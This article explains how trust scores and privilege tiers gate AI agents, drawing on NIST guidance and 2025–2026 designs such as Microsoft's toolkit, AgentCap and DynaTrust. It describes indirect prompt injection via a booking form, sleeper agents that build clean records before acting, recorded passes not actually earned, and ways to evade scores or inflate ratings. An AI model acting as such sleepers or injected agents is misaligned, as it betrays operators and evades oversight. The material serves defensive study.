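# Trust tiers and adaptive dormancy for AI agents

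## Why an agent's privileges are made to depend on its behaviour

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that query a database, send mail, run code or change network settings. In a trust-tier system, software outside the agent keeps a score of its recent behaviour, and the score determines which kinds of action the agent may take. When the score falls too low, or the agent commits a severe violation, the software makes the agent dormant. A dormant agent keeps its identity and records but may not act on live systems until a person or a rule restores it. Most of the published designs date from 2025 and 2026, and most are proposals or simulations rather than reports from systems in service.

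### Tools, credentials and gates

An agent's model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a restart command and the service to restart. A separate program runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

Before a tool runs, the system that owns it has to check who is calling and whether that caller is allowed to do what it requests. A credential, such as a secret key or a signed token, identifies the caller. A privilege is a kind of action that an identity may take, such as reading records or changing a configuration. In Microsoft's sample code for its agent software, an agent named data-analyst has two privileges, reading data and writing reports, and a human sponsor who is accountable for it. The gate is the software that checks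 each tool call against the caller's privileges and allows or refuses it.

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* places the gate outside the agent's process, so the gate can refuse an action without the agent's cooperation. An instruction to the agent, such as "never change the configuration at night", is a much weaker barrier because text the model reads later may override it.

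In a hypothetical hospital, an agent maintains the appointment system. It has privileges to read logs, open tickets for the technical staff, restart services, change configuration and delegate work to other agents. One night, text-message reminders to patients stop going out. The agent reads the log, finds that the reminder service has run out of memory, restarts it and opens a ticket describing the fault. The gate allows all three calls because the credential is genuine and each action is on the agent's list.

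Security engineers draw up such a list by the rule of least privilege, which gives an identity only the privileges its task requires. The rule is central to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the hospital, it keeps the agent out of the payroll and the medical records. But the agent's job requires restarts and configuration changes, so the rule has to allow them, and either can bring the appointment system down.

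### What fixed permissions miss

An administrator usually sets an agent's privileges once, at deployment. AWS points out that this practice assumes whoever holds the privileges behaves consistently. Agents built on language models violate this assumption, because a new prompt or a model update can make an accurate agent inaccurate from one day to the next.

Suppose a supplier updates the hospital agent's model over a weekend, and the new version misclassifies routine warnings about slow responses as failures. On Monday morning the agent restarts the booking service forty times. Its credential is still genuine and restarting is still one of its privileges, so the gate allows every restart.

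A manipulated input can do similar damage to an agent whose model is sound. The agent reads the log, which records what patients type into the free-text box on the hospital's booking form. If an attacker types a sentence there phrased as an order from the technical staff, the agent may carry it out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In 2020, NIST warned of the general risk that an attacker could trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform.

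When agents delegate tasks, an attack on one can affect the others. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a case in which a user gives a task to agent A, A passes part of it to agent B, and B passes part of that to agent C, which calls a protected tool. If an attacker takes over A after the delegation, B and C still hold valid credentials. A gate that checks only C's identity, privileges and current request will let the call through. An attack can also spread from C back to B and A if C reads malicious content and its results reach them.

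An agent can also misunderstand a request, even when nobody has attacked the system and no component has failed. For example, a ticket asks the hospital agent to close online booking on Friday because of a public holiday, and the agent closes it every Friday.

Least privilege does not protect against any of these cases, because the agent does only what its list permits. NIST acknowledges the same limit for human accounts, noting that an attacker with a human-resources employee's credentials and work computer may still get into the employee database.

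An agent's behaviour over time provides evidence that no single call contains. NIST distinguishes a "singular" trust algorithm, which evaluates each request alone, from a "contextual" one, which also considers the requester's recent history. Its example is a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. A contextual algorithm may send an alert if the count suddenly passes 100, while a singular one may miss the change because each request is acceptable on its own. Similarly, software with a record of the hospital agent's usual week could treat forty restarts in a morning as grounds for withdrawing the restart privilege.

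A behavioural score only works for errors that leave a pattern. In the record, one wrong configuration change looks much like a right one, and the agent that misread the Friday ticket would keep its good score until a patient or a clerk complained. The score is therefore better at cutting short a run of bad actions than at preventing the first one. AWS acknowledges that evaluating actions afterwards cannot undo damage, and its design also screens each call before it runs.

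AWS also gives a reason that concerns usefulness more than safety. It says most teams choose between full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access, which wastes most of what the agent could do. A record of good work gives an operator some basis for granting access between the two, and for widening it later.

### From risk-adaptive access control to AI agents

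The idea that access should vary with circumstances predates AI agents. Traditional rules for classified information require a security clearance and a "need to know", and a computer that applies them refuses anyone who lacks either. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, an undated paper on information sharing in the US Department of Defense, argues that commanders in the field instead share classified material under poor security conditions when they judge that the operation depends on it.

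The paper proposed that software should imitate that judgement. The system would estimate the security risk of granting each request, based on the trustworthiness of the people, the strength of the computers, the threat in their surroundings and the value of the information. If the risk exceeded the level that policy accepts, the system would check whether policy allowed operational need to outweigh it and, if so, whether the need was great enough. Troops under heavy fire, for example, might receive a piece of information whatever the risk of a leak. The system would then store the decision and its reasons for use in later decisions.

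McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, slides from the US National Security Agency, asked whether accomplishing the mission is more important than preserving the security controls on information. He presented the model that September at a NIST workshop on privilege management. The term later entered the US government's security vocabulary. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* describes a policy that weighs operational need, risk and heuristics, meaning lessons from earlier decisions. The original paper projected that full implementation would not come before 2016, and it listed producing "meaningful and consistent risk calculations" among the capabilities that engineers had yet to develop.

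Zero trust came from a different worry, that an intruder who got past the edge of a company's network could move about freely. Companies used to defend that edge and trust whatever was inside it. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against relying on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research company Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust". NIST's version assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. It requires a separate access decision for each session with each resource, grants the least privilege that the task needs, and allows "previously observed behavior" to count in the decision. It covers applications and other non-human requesters as well as people.

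It also contains an early form of the mechanism that agent designers now use. NIST calls this a score-based trust algorithm. Software computes a confidence level from several weighted sources of data and compares it with a threshold for the resource. If the score is too low, the software refuses the request or reduces the requester's privileges, for example by allowing a file to be read but not written. However, NIST did not define a ranked set of named levels or a procedure for regaining lost access.

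*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) argues that login protocols built for people and conventional applications give agents permissions that are too coarse and too static, and proposes "Trust-Adaptive Runtime Environments" as one remedy. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) separates two easily confused questions: what condition an agent is in, and how much authority it should hold in that condition. Two operators could agree on an agent's condition and still disagree about how much authority it should hold. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) would attach a trust tier and a behaviour score to an agent's identity, where gateways and other agents could read them. It is a single author's draft and not an internet standard.

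Khan and Syed supply the most useful piece of notation. They write $D_i$ for the largest set of permissions that agent $i$ has legitimately received, and $E_i(t)$ for the permissions it can actually use at time $t$. Their basic constraint is

$$E_i(t) \subseteq D_i$$

so that a change in circumstances can shrink what an agent may do now, or restore it, but can never carry it past the original grant. If the hospital agent delegates log reading and restarts to a helper, those two privileges make up the helper's $D$. After a security alert, policy might cut its $E$ to log reading alone while its credential stays valid. Khan and Syed work through example cases on paper and report no experiment.

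### Microsoft's toolkit and Ericsson's proposal

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced open-source software that intercepts every agent action before it runs and scores each agent on a five-tier scale from 0 to 1000. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* recommends settings for people who install the software, but reports no measurements of how well they work.

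In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), Sharma, Uttam and Kumar of the telecom manufacturer Ericsson propose a shared record that would warn one vendor's agents when another vendor's tool has become unreliable. Their design scores the tools that agents call, not the agents, and they tested it only in a simulation with 15 agents and 30 tools.

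Sharma and colleagues use a running example to show why one would score a tool. A program that recommends antenna angles and transmission power receives a faulty model update, and its recommendations begin to drift from the values that the operator approved. Its owner notices and restricts it, but another company's agent is not notified and keeps applying the bad recommendations. The tool is fully authorised throughout, so checking its identity and permissions would not detect the fault. Sharma and colleagues conclude that zero trust, which they describe as a series of yes-or-no decisions, addresses a different problem. They understate what the NIST text covers, which includes scores, behavioural history and partial reductions of access. Their stronger point is that a restriction imposed by one company has to become visible to the others.

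The rules of the Ericsson design would be fairly easy to apply to agents, since software can move an agent between states as easily as a tool. Its simulated results apply less well, because an agent may find other advice or keep the last safe setting when an operator stops a tool it uses, but stopping the agent removes the system that was doing the work.

### Stopping too often and stopping too late

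Any rule for stopping agents will sometimes stop one that is working correctly (false dormancy) and sometimes fail to stop one that is not (missed dormancy). NIST considered the equivalent errors, mistaking harmless actions for attacks and attacks for normal activity, the biggest risk in using automated technology to configure and enforce security policy. It recommended regular retuning to reduce them. Unless the evidence improves, however, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A hospital that stops its agent after five server restarts in a morning will catch a faulty update early, but it will also stop a sound agent on a day when a failing server needs six.

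Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is malfunctioning, $C_F$ the cost of stopping a sound agent and $C_M$ the cost of leaving a faulty one at work. Stopping has the lower expected cost when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

With invented figures, if a missed dormancy costs nine times as much as a false one, the hospital should stop the agent as soon as $p$ exceeds 10 per cent. Of the agents stopped right at that threshold, nine in ten would be sound. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. (Trust scores do not slot into this formula directly: the Microsoft and Ericsson scores are weighted tallies of recorded events, not probabilities.)

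Sharma and colleagues think it is better to restrict a tool that might soon fail than to leave a compromised one in use. They accept that, in their simulation, nearly a third of the tools restricted because of a dependency showed no observable fault. This is reasonable when something else can take over the work. It is harder to defend at the hospital if no member of staff knows how to keep bookings running without the agent.

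Risk-adaptable access control allowed operational need to outweigh risk. The score in Microsoft's guide combines policy compliance, task success, absence of anomalies and the state of the agent's credentials, but it doesn't account for how badly the work is needed. The same fall in score would therefore stop the hospital's agent whether it happened on a quiet Sunday night or during the Monday rush, unless the staff had made separate arrangements for the service.

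## The trust score: how it is computed and what it can predict

Before a gate can act on an agent's record, software has to reduce the record to a number. Three formulas recur in the published designs. A weighted average combines several measures of conduct, a multiplicative update moves the previous score after every event, and the Beta model counts good and bad outcomes. (Ericsson's design for tools adds up penalties instead.)

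### A weighted average of four components

Microsoft gives an agent four component scores, each from 0 to 1000, and combines them into a total on the same scale:

$$S = 0.35\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,B + 0.15\,I$$

$C$ is compliance, the share of the agent's actions that followed policy over the last 1,000 actions or seven days, whichever is longer. $T$ is task success. $B$ is behaviour, which falls when the monitoring software detects an anomaly such as a burst of activity or use of an unexpected tool. $I$ is identity, which depends on valid, recently renewed credentials and a verified human sponsor.

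A policy violation takes 50 points off $C$, a failed task takes 100 off $T$ and an anomaly takes 200 off $B$. After weighting, the violation costs the agent 17.5 points of its total, the failed task 25 and the anomaly 50. (The guide's sample report shows a total of 750 for components that come to 772.5 under this formula, so anyone who installs the software should check what it actually computes.)

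Suppose the hospital agent triggers five anomalies in a morning and is perfect in every other respect. Its behaviour score is zero, and its total is

$$0.35 \times 1000 + 0.25 \times 1000 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 1000 = 750$$

On Microsoft's scale, 700 to 899 is the "Trusted" tier, so the agent keeps elevated privileges. A sixth anomaly would not lower its score further, because the component is already at its minimum. By the same calculation, an agent with a compliance score of zero and perfect scores on every other component would get 650, which is more than Microsoft gives a newly registered agent.

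An average lets a high score in one component offset a low score in another. That is reasonable if the components are interchangeable, but up-to-date credentials do not make forty needless restarts less harmful. Microsoft's guide therefore has a separate rule that lets an anomaly send an agent from any tier straight to quarantine, whatever its total score. In the worst cases, this rule protects the service much more than the average does.

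Another remedy is to change the average. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, combine component scores $T_\ell$ with weights $\alpha_\ell$ that add up to 1, using a generalised mean with a negative exponent $p$:

$$\Phi_p = \Big(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, T_\ell^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p < 0$$

The more negative $p$ is, the closer the result comes to the lowest component. With Microsoft's weights, an agent that scores 200 for behaviour and 1000 for everything else has an ordinary average of 800. With $p = -1$ the result is 500, and it approaches 200 as $p$ goes to $-\infty$. If the behaviour score is zero, the total is zero for every negative $p$, so that case needs no override. But one faulty sensor can now give a low total to an agent whose other components are excellent.

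### A score that moves after every event

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gate that issues a short-lived permission for each call it approves. It keeps a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1 for each agent and changes it after every outcome:

$$t' = t + r(1-t) \quad \text{after a normal outcome}$$

$$t' = t(1-d) \quad \text{after an anomaly}$$

By default the score starts at 0.8, with $r = 0.01$ and $d = 0.3$. A normal outcome raises the score by one per cent of the gap between it and 1, so the first one lifts it from 0.8 to 0.802. An anomaly removes 30 per cent of the current score. Starting from 0.8, three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write privileges after the second anomaly. After the third, its score is below the threshold of 0.3 and it loses all its privileges, a state Suresh and Gao call sandboxing.

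Because the loss is proportional to the score, nothing else in the agent's record can offset it, which avoids the problem of the averaged 750. The difficulty is instead in defining an anomaly. AgentCap counts any executed call that the surrounding software labels anomalous and any request that the gate refuses. Counting refusals catches an agent that is probing for gaps in the policy, but it also penalises a sound agent that asks for things in the wrong order.

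Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations, varying one setting at a time. Raising $d$ from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced the number of anomalies before sandboxing from ten to one. Raising the sandbox threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced that number from four to two, and raising the starting score from 0.6 to 1.0 increased it from two to four. Neither the recovery rate nor the threshold for losing write privileges made any difference. Each trial also included one legitimate request, which no configuration blocked.

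The formula gives these same counts for an unbroken run of anomalies, so the sweep mainly confirms that the software applies the formula correctly. It did not test the situation an operator will face, in which a mostly sound agent works for weeks and the monitoring software occasionally mislabels its actions. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which is too few to estimate how often such an agent would lose its privileges.

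The same paper reports fewer successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can misdirect an agent. The attack success rate fell from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent for GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero for GPT-5.4. But besides the trust score, the gate checks the purpose of each call, the steps that must precede it and the origin of sensitive inputs such as a payment recipient. None of the paper's five controlled scenarios tests the score separately from these other checks, so although the attack figures are good evidence for checking every call, they only weakly support the score itself.

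### Counting good and bad outcomes

The Beta model treats an agent's reliability as an unknown quantity and estimates it from a tally. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the version that Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002 to agents that negotiate with one another. If an agent has $g$ good outcomes and $b$ bad ones, its trust score is

$$T = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each level of reliability is given the agent's record. The formula adds 1 to the number of good outcomes and 2 to the total because it assumes that every level is equally plausible before any evidence, so a new agent starts at 0.5. An agent with nine good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.83, while an agent with ninety good and ten bad scores 0.89. Both succeeded 90% of the time, but the first agent's score is closer to 0.5 because its record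 is shorter.

Designers usually modify the tally in two ways. They multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, each time they add new evidence, so that recent conduct weighs more. They also count each bad outcome $\omega$ times, so that an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. Nipu and colleagues work out where such a score settles. If a fraction $\rho$ of outcomes is good, the expected good count approaches $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ and the expected bad count approaches $\omega(1-\rho)/(1-\gamma)$. The forgetting factor cancels, which leaves

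$$T^{*} = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \omega(1-\rho)}$$

With $\omega = 3$, the trust score of an agent that is right nine times in ten settles at 0.75. In the paper's numerical simulation, scores differed from the formula's value by 0.007 on average.

A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the agent's next action has a 75 per cent chance of being right. If an operator reads it that way and sets a threshold of 0.8 to admit agents that are right 80 per cent of the time, the threshold will exclude agents that are right 90 per cent of the time.

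AgentCap's update has a long-run average of the same form as the formula above, with $d/r$ in place of $\omega$. This follows from solving for the $t$ at which the expected gain, $\rho\, r(1-t)$, equals the expected loss, $(1-\rho)\,d\,t$. At the default settings, $d/r$ is 30. An agent with one anomaly in a hundred events will average about 0.77, and one with an anomaly in twenty will average about 0.39, close enough to the sandbox threshold that its score will eventually cross it. In the long run, the two families of formula differ mainly in how much weight they give to failures.

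### Whether the signals measure conduct

An operator who grants privileges based on a trust score makes four assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold: the signals behind the score measure what the agent did, past conduct predicts future conduct, the agent that earned the score is the one that will act next, and nobody can easily inflate the score.

A task recorded as successful may not have been. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-examines recorded results from five agent configurations on a benchmark called ALE. It applies four checks: whether the agent earned a recorded pass, whether a recorded failure was justified, whether the agent's account of its work matched what happened, and whether the result held up when the agent repeated the task. Only 22.6 per cent of recorded passes met all four. Every model sometimes produced a passing answer without computing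 it, and between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks changed score band between runs. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2 per cent of 180 recorded passes held up, and most of the others failed because they were unstable.

These figures mean that one recorded success is weak evidence about an agent, and such records make up a quarter of Microsoft's score. They do not mean that three-quarters of the successes were fake, because a pass can be unstable without being false. The hospital can improve the evidence by recording a success only when a separate program sees the next batch of reminders go out, which is much closer to what the hospital cares about. If it instead records a success whenever the restart command returns without an error, the agent will look reliable even when patients still receive no reminders.

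AgentCap leaves this labelling to the organisation that installs it. Suresh and Gao treat outcome labels as security-critical settings that the operator has to get right. This division of labour is fair, but labelling errors affect the score under any formula, and a false alarm lowers it as much as a real offence does.

### Rare acts, unfamiliar tasks and clusters of failures

Even a perfectly accurate record may not include the act that matters most, because the agent may not have done it yet. Suppose the hospital agent deletes the appointment database, on average, once in 10,000 actions. The chance that it does not do so in its first 1,000 actions is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 per cent. After those 1,000 clean actions, its plain Beta score is 1001/1002, or about 0.999, the same as that of an agent that would never delete the database. No choice of $\gamma$ or $\omega$ will separate the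 two agents, because these settings only reweight events that have occurred.

Defenders of trust scores can reply that the score is not the only safeguard. AgentCap requires a call to meet seven conditions, one of which is a sufficient score, and a high score cannot compensate for failing any of the other six. Microsoft gives failures in production tasks triple weight and can quarantine an agent after a single event. AgentCap's other conditions can prevent a catastrophic deletion if someone has written a rule against it, whereas Microsoft's measures can only prevent a repeat. This defense works when operators use the score to take privileges away, but it is less convincing when they treat a clean record as a reason to drop the other checks.

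A record also covers some kinds of work better than others. The hospital agent may have read 5,000 logs correctly but changed the configuration only twice. A single score combines the two and makes the agent look experienced at both. An operator could keep a separate score for each skill, but a new skill would then start with almost no evidence, and the operator may be tempted to count evidence from other skills towards it. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) analyses how an attacker can exploit this by building a reputation in one skill and using it to gain trust in another. Its defences limit the attacker's gain but don't eliminate it.

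A plain count also ignores the timing of failures. Forty bad restarts in one morning count the same as forty spread over a year, although the first pattern suggests a single cause, such as a faulty update, that is still at work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, found that language models take timing into account when they judge each other. In her experiment, teams of four agents played a series of games in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. One teammate followed a script that made it fail in chosen games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that teammate when its two failures came in consecutive games, and 24 per cent when they were far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 53 and 37 per cent.

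Chen's result, based on ten runs of each schedule, describes how some models form suspicions. It does not establish that those suspicions predict failure better than a count of failures would. Taking the timing of failures into account is still sensible for a gate. A forgetting factor partly does this, since failures close together lower the score more than failures that have time to fade in between.

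### When the agent behind the score changes

A trust score is attached to an agent's registered name. The agent itself is a model together with its instructions, memory and tools, and an operator can replace any of these without changing the name.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only the model changes. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) received the same description of a compliance-minded office assistant, the same memories of resisting pressure and the same rules. Each model then worked through scenarios from 12 regulated fields. It first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose between several courses of action, and was then challenged on its choice. A separate model judged the answers.

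Across 5,760 runs, some but not all model swaps changed the agent's compliance by more than the normal variation between repeated runs of one model. All three models promised full compliance beforehand, so an operator could not have detected these changes by asking the new agent whether it would follow the rules. The shared description and memories made one model much more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two. An agent's good record with one model may therefore depend heavily on a description and memories that have little effect on the next model.

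The experiment undermines the assumption that an agent's conduct is preserved when an operator carries over its files. But it replaced a model from one family with a model from another, and the agents chose from lists of options instead of operating real tools, so it does not show how often a supplier's routine update changes an agent's conduct.

One reply is to let the score expire. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of version should cancel earlier evidence and require new validation, though an agent that is updated every fortnight might then never build up a useful record. The gate also has to detect the change. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes software that fingerprints an agent's approved definition, including its model, prompt and tools, and raises an alert when the current definition no longer matches. The fingerprint covers only what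 is in that definition, so it would stay the same if the hospital agent obeyed an order hidden in a patient's form.

Delegation raises a similar problem. In Microsoft's scheme, when an agent creates a helper, the helper starts with 70 per cent of that agent's score. The helper of an agent with 900 points starts at 630, while a newly registered agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600, although neither has done any work. Quadri also reduces trust in an agent, as well as in its helper, when the helper misbehaves under its direction. Otherwise an agent could keep a clean record by delegating its worst actions to helpers.

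### Agents that behave well until a trigger

The most serious objection is that an agent may behave well because good behaviour brings privileges. Security researchers call such an agent a sleeper. An attacker may have planted instructions in its memory or tampered with its model so that it waits for a particular date, phrase or request. A trust score makes the attack more dangerous because the sleeper builds up a clean record while it waits and has its widest privileges on the day it acts. Microsoft limits increases to 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before a promotion, which keeps an agent from rising quickly but doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to wait.

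*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied a Beta score to agents that write to a shared memory, in a simulation with synthetic data. Each agent started at 0.667 and performed 200 operations. Honest agents finished at about 0.945, and an agent that wrote false entries throughout finished at 0.048. A sleeper that worked honestly for 100 operations and then began to write false entries finished at 0.249, below the 0.3 at which the system blocks further writing. Counting good and bad operations equally would have left the sleeper near 0.5, so its low score depends heavily on the extra penalty for bad conduct. The paper does not report how many false entries the sleeper wrote before its score fell below 0.3, and that number determines the damage.

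In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a Beta score against sleepers with real language models. Teams of agents wrote programs together, and some of the coding agents worked normally until a trigger appeared, then slipped harmful instructions or code into the team's messages. Ordinary programming problems outnumbered the triggers five to one.

The defence works in three steps. A small model first screens each message between agents, lets clearly harmless ones through and refers the rest to a jury of other agents with relevant roles and good scores. Each juror votes on whether the message is harmful, and its vote counts in proportion to its own trust score multiplied by its stated confidence. The verdict then updates the sender's tallies:

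$$\alpha' = \alpha + w\,s, \qquad \beta' = \beta + w\,\Psi\,(1-s), \qquad T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a safe message and 0 for an unsafe one, $w$ is larger for critical tasks, and $\Psi$ is a penalty factor well above 1. When $T$ falls below 0.3, the system disconnects the agent and starts a replacement with the same role but without the corrupted memory.

Li and colleagues ran the test on four frameworks for building agent teams (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev) with five models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini; DeepSeek-V3; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash). They compared their method with using no defence, with an existing defence called AgentShield, and with a strict rule they call "zero trust", which isolates an agent after its first failed check.

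| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after first failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield blocked 48.7 per cent of attacks on average. All these figures exclude the roughly 7 per cent of attacks that the models refused without help. Some of the paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent. It reports an improvement of 41.7 per cent over AgentShield, but the averages differ by 43.7 percentage points. It also reports that every result was above 86 per cent, but one combination of framework and model reached 85.4 per cent.

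Li and colleagues also ran the system with the screening and the jury but without the trust history. Averaged over the twenty combinations, it blocked about 80 per cent of attacks instead of 92 and wrongly flagged 6.6 per cent of harmless tasks instead of 2.4. This is the best evidence here that a running score adds something to checks on individual messages, because the score reduced both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. The last column of the table counts tasks, and the paper does not report how many sound agents the system disconnected.

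A single run of 100 turns, with 20 attacks mixed into normal work, shows how the score changes. The compromised agent's score dropped sharply at attacks such as those on turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered during the harmless work that followed. On turn 69 it reached 0.226, and the system replaced the agent. The replacement had a score of about 0.95 within its first three turns and blocked another attack on turn 89.

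Whether isolating the agent at turn 69 counts as a success depends on what happened before then. The strict rule would have isolated it by turn 7. DynaTrust kept it working for another 62 turns because its score is meant to tolerate occasional mistakes, and it relied on the screening and the jury to stop individual attacks. According to the paper, one confidently detected malicious act can collapse an agent's score, but in this run the score dropped sharply twice without collapsing. A sleeper that needs only one successful act would have had several opportunities.

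The replacement worked because the researchers had planted the fault in one agent. If the trigger had been in the model itself, a second copy of that model would have had it too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group of colluding agents could dominate a jury and that the voting adds delay and cost. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

Nipu and colleagues propose scoring several qualities separately to make the sleeper's task harder. A sleeper may stay polite and cooperative while its factual reliability collapses, and a score for cooperation alone would miss this. In their design, low trust in factual reliability reduces the usable trust in every other quality, and the generalised mean pulls the total towards the lowest score. They prove that if trust in factual reliability falls to $\delta$, the total cannot exceed $\kappa\delta$,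 where $\kappa$ is the smallest weight raised to the power $1/p$. With five equal weights and $p = -1$, $\kappa$ is 5, so the proof guarantees that the agent loses a privilege with a threshold of 0.8 only once trust in factual reliability falls below 0.16. A separate minimum for that quality can catch the fall earlier.

The proof also assumes that each quality has a working test, such as a set of questions with known answers. A sleeper that recognises the tests and passes them keeps its score. Nipu and colleagues support their design with a numerical study but did not run it on language models.

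### Inflated and invented ratings

Inside one company, the gate writes the record from events it observes. Agents that work for strangers need a record that others can read. A large natural experiment with such records began in January 2026, when ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum. ERC-8004 is a protocol for registering AI agents and publishing feedback about them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

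| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of any interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the agents were not functional. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

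Reviewers used different scales in the same field. Some gave marks out of 5 or 100, some recorded yes or no, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The protocol's built-in summary takes the mean of whatever the reader selects, and it places almost no limit on the size of a value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. By Xiong and colleagues' formula, a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. Limiting each rating to 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one extra perfect rating to reach a mean of 90.

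The protocol forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around the ban by opening a new account. Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing where each reviewer's first money came from and flagging groups with a common source. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, but the largest groups also reused the same ratings and labels across agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised an agent's mean rating by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

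An open market also weakens punishment. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that abandons its identity after serious misconduct and returns under a new one. The agent loses its score and its record, so the penalty can be no greater than the value of that record, which is close to nothing for an agent with a short history.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the protocol fix a unit and range for each kind of rating, replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, limit how much one reviewer or one source of funds can contribute, and tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify. An attacker has to control about half of the ratings to move a median at will, but only one to move the mean of ratings that have no fixed range. They have not built or tested a registry with these changes.

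The hospital's own gate avoids most of these weaknesses because strangers cannot write to its log and because Microsoft's and AgentCap's formulas both limit the effect of a single event. The weaknesses return if the hospital buys an agent from a supplier and accepts the score that comes with it. To judge that score, hospital staff would need the underlying events, the version of the model that produced them and some proof that the work took place.

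## Privilege tiers: what an agent may do at each level

A trust score has no effect unless the gate has rules for what each score permits. Most designs group the scores into tiers. A complete tier definition covers the actions an agent may take, the approval it needs before taking them, and how it is monitored. In Khan and Syed's notation, the tier selects the usable permissions $E$ from the original grant $D$, so even an agent in the top tier has only the permissions its owner granted.

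### Microsoft's five tiers

Microsoft divides its scale from 0 to 1000 as follows.

| Tier | Score | Typical capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Verified Partner | 900–1000 | Full access, delegation to other agents, deployment of software to live systems |
| Trusted | 700–899 | Elevated privileges, write access, sensitive data |
| Standard | 500–699 | Read access, non-sensitive writes, standard calls to other programs |
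| Probationary | 300–499 | Read access only, few tools, a log of every action |
| Untrusted | 0–299 | Blocked or sandboxed, no external access |

These tiers are mainly descriptive. In Microsoft's sample code, the gate compares the agent's score with the action's threshold. The guide recommends three sets of thresholds.

| Action | Conservative | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | 300 | 200 | 100 |
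| Write data | 600 | 500 | 300 |
| Send email | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Deploy software | 800 | 700 | 500 |
| Delegate to another organisation | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| Administer the system | 950 | 900 | 800 |

Microsoft recommends the conservative set for regulated industries, the moderate set for most companies and the permissive set for internal tools and experiments. A newly registered agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600 points, so it could deploy software on its first day under the permissive set. It would need another 100 points under the moderate set and another 200 under the conservative set.

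The sets also differ in whether bad behaviour can take away an agent's right to deploy. Anomalies alone cannot bring an otherwise perfect agent's score below 750. Such an agent would lose the right at its fifth anomaly under the conservative set, but under the other two it would keep it no matter how many anomalies it triggered, unless the separate quarantine rule stopped it.

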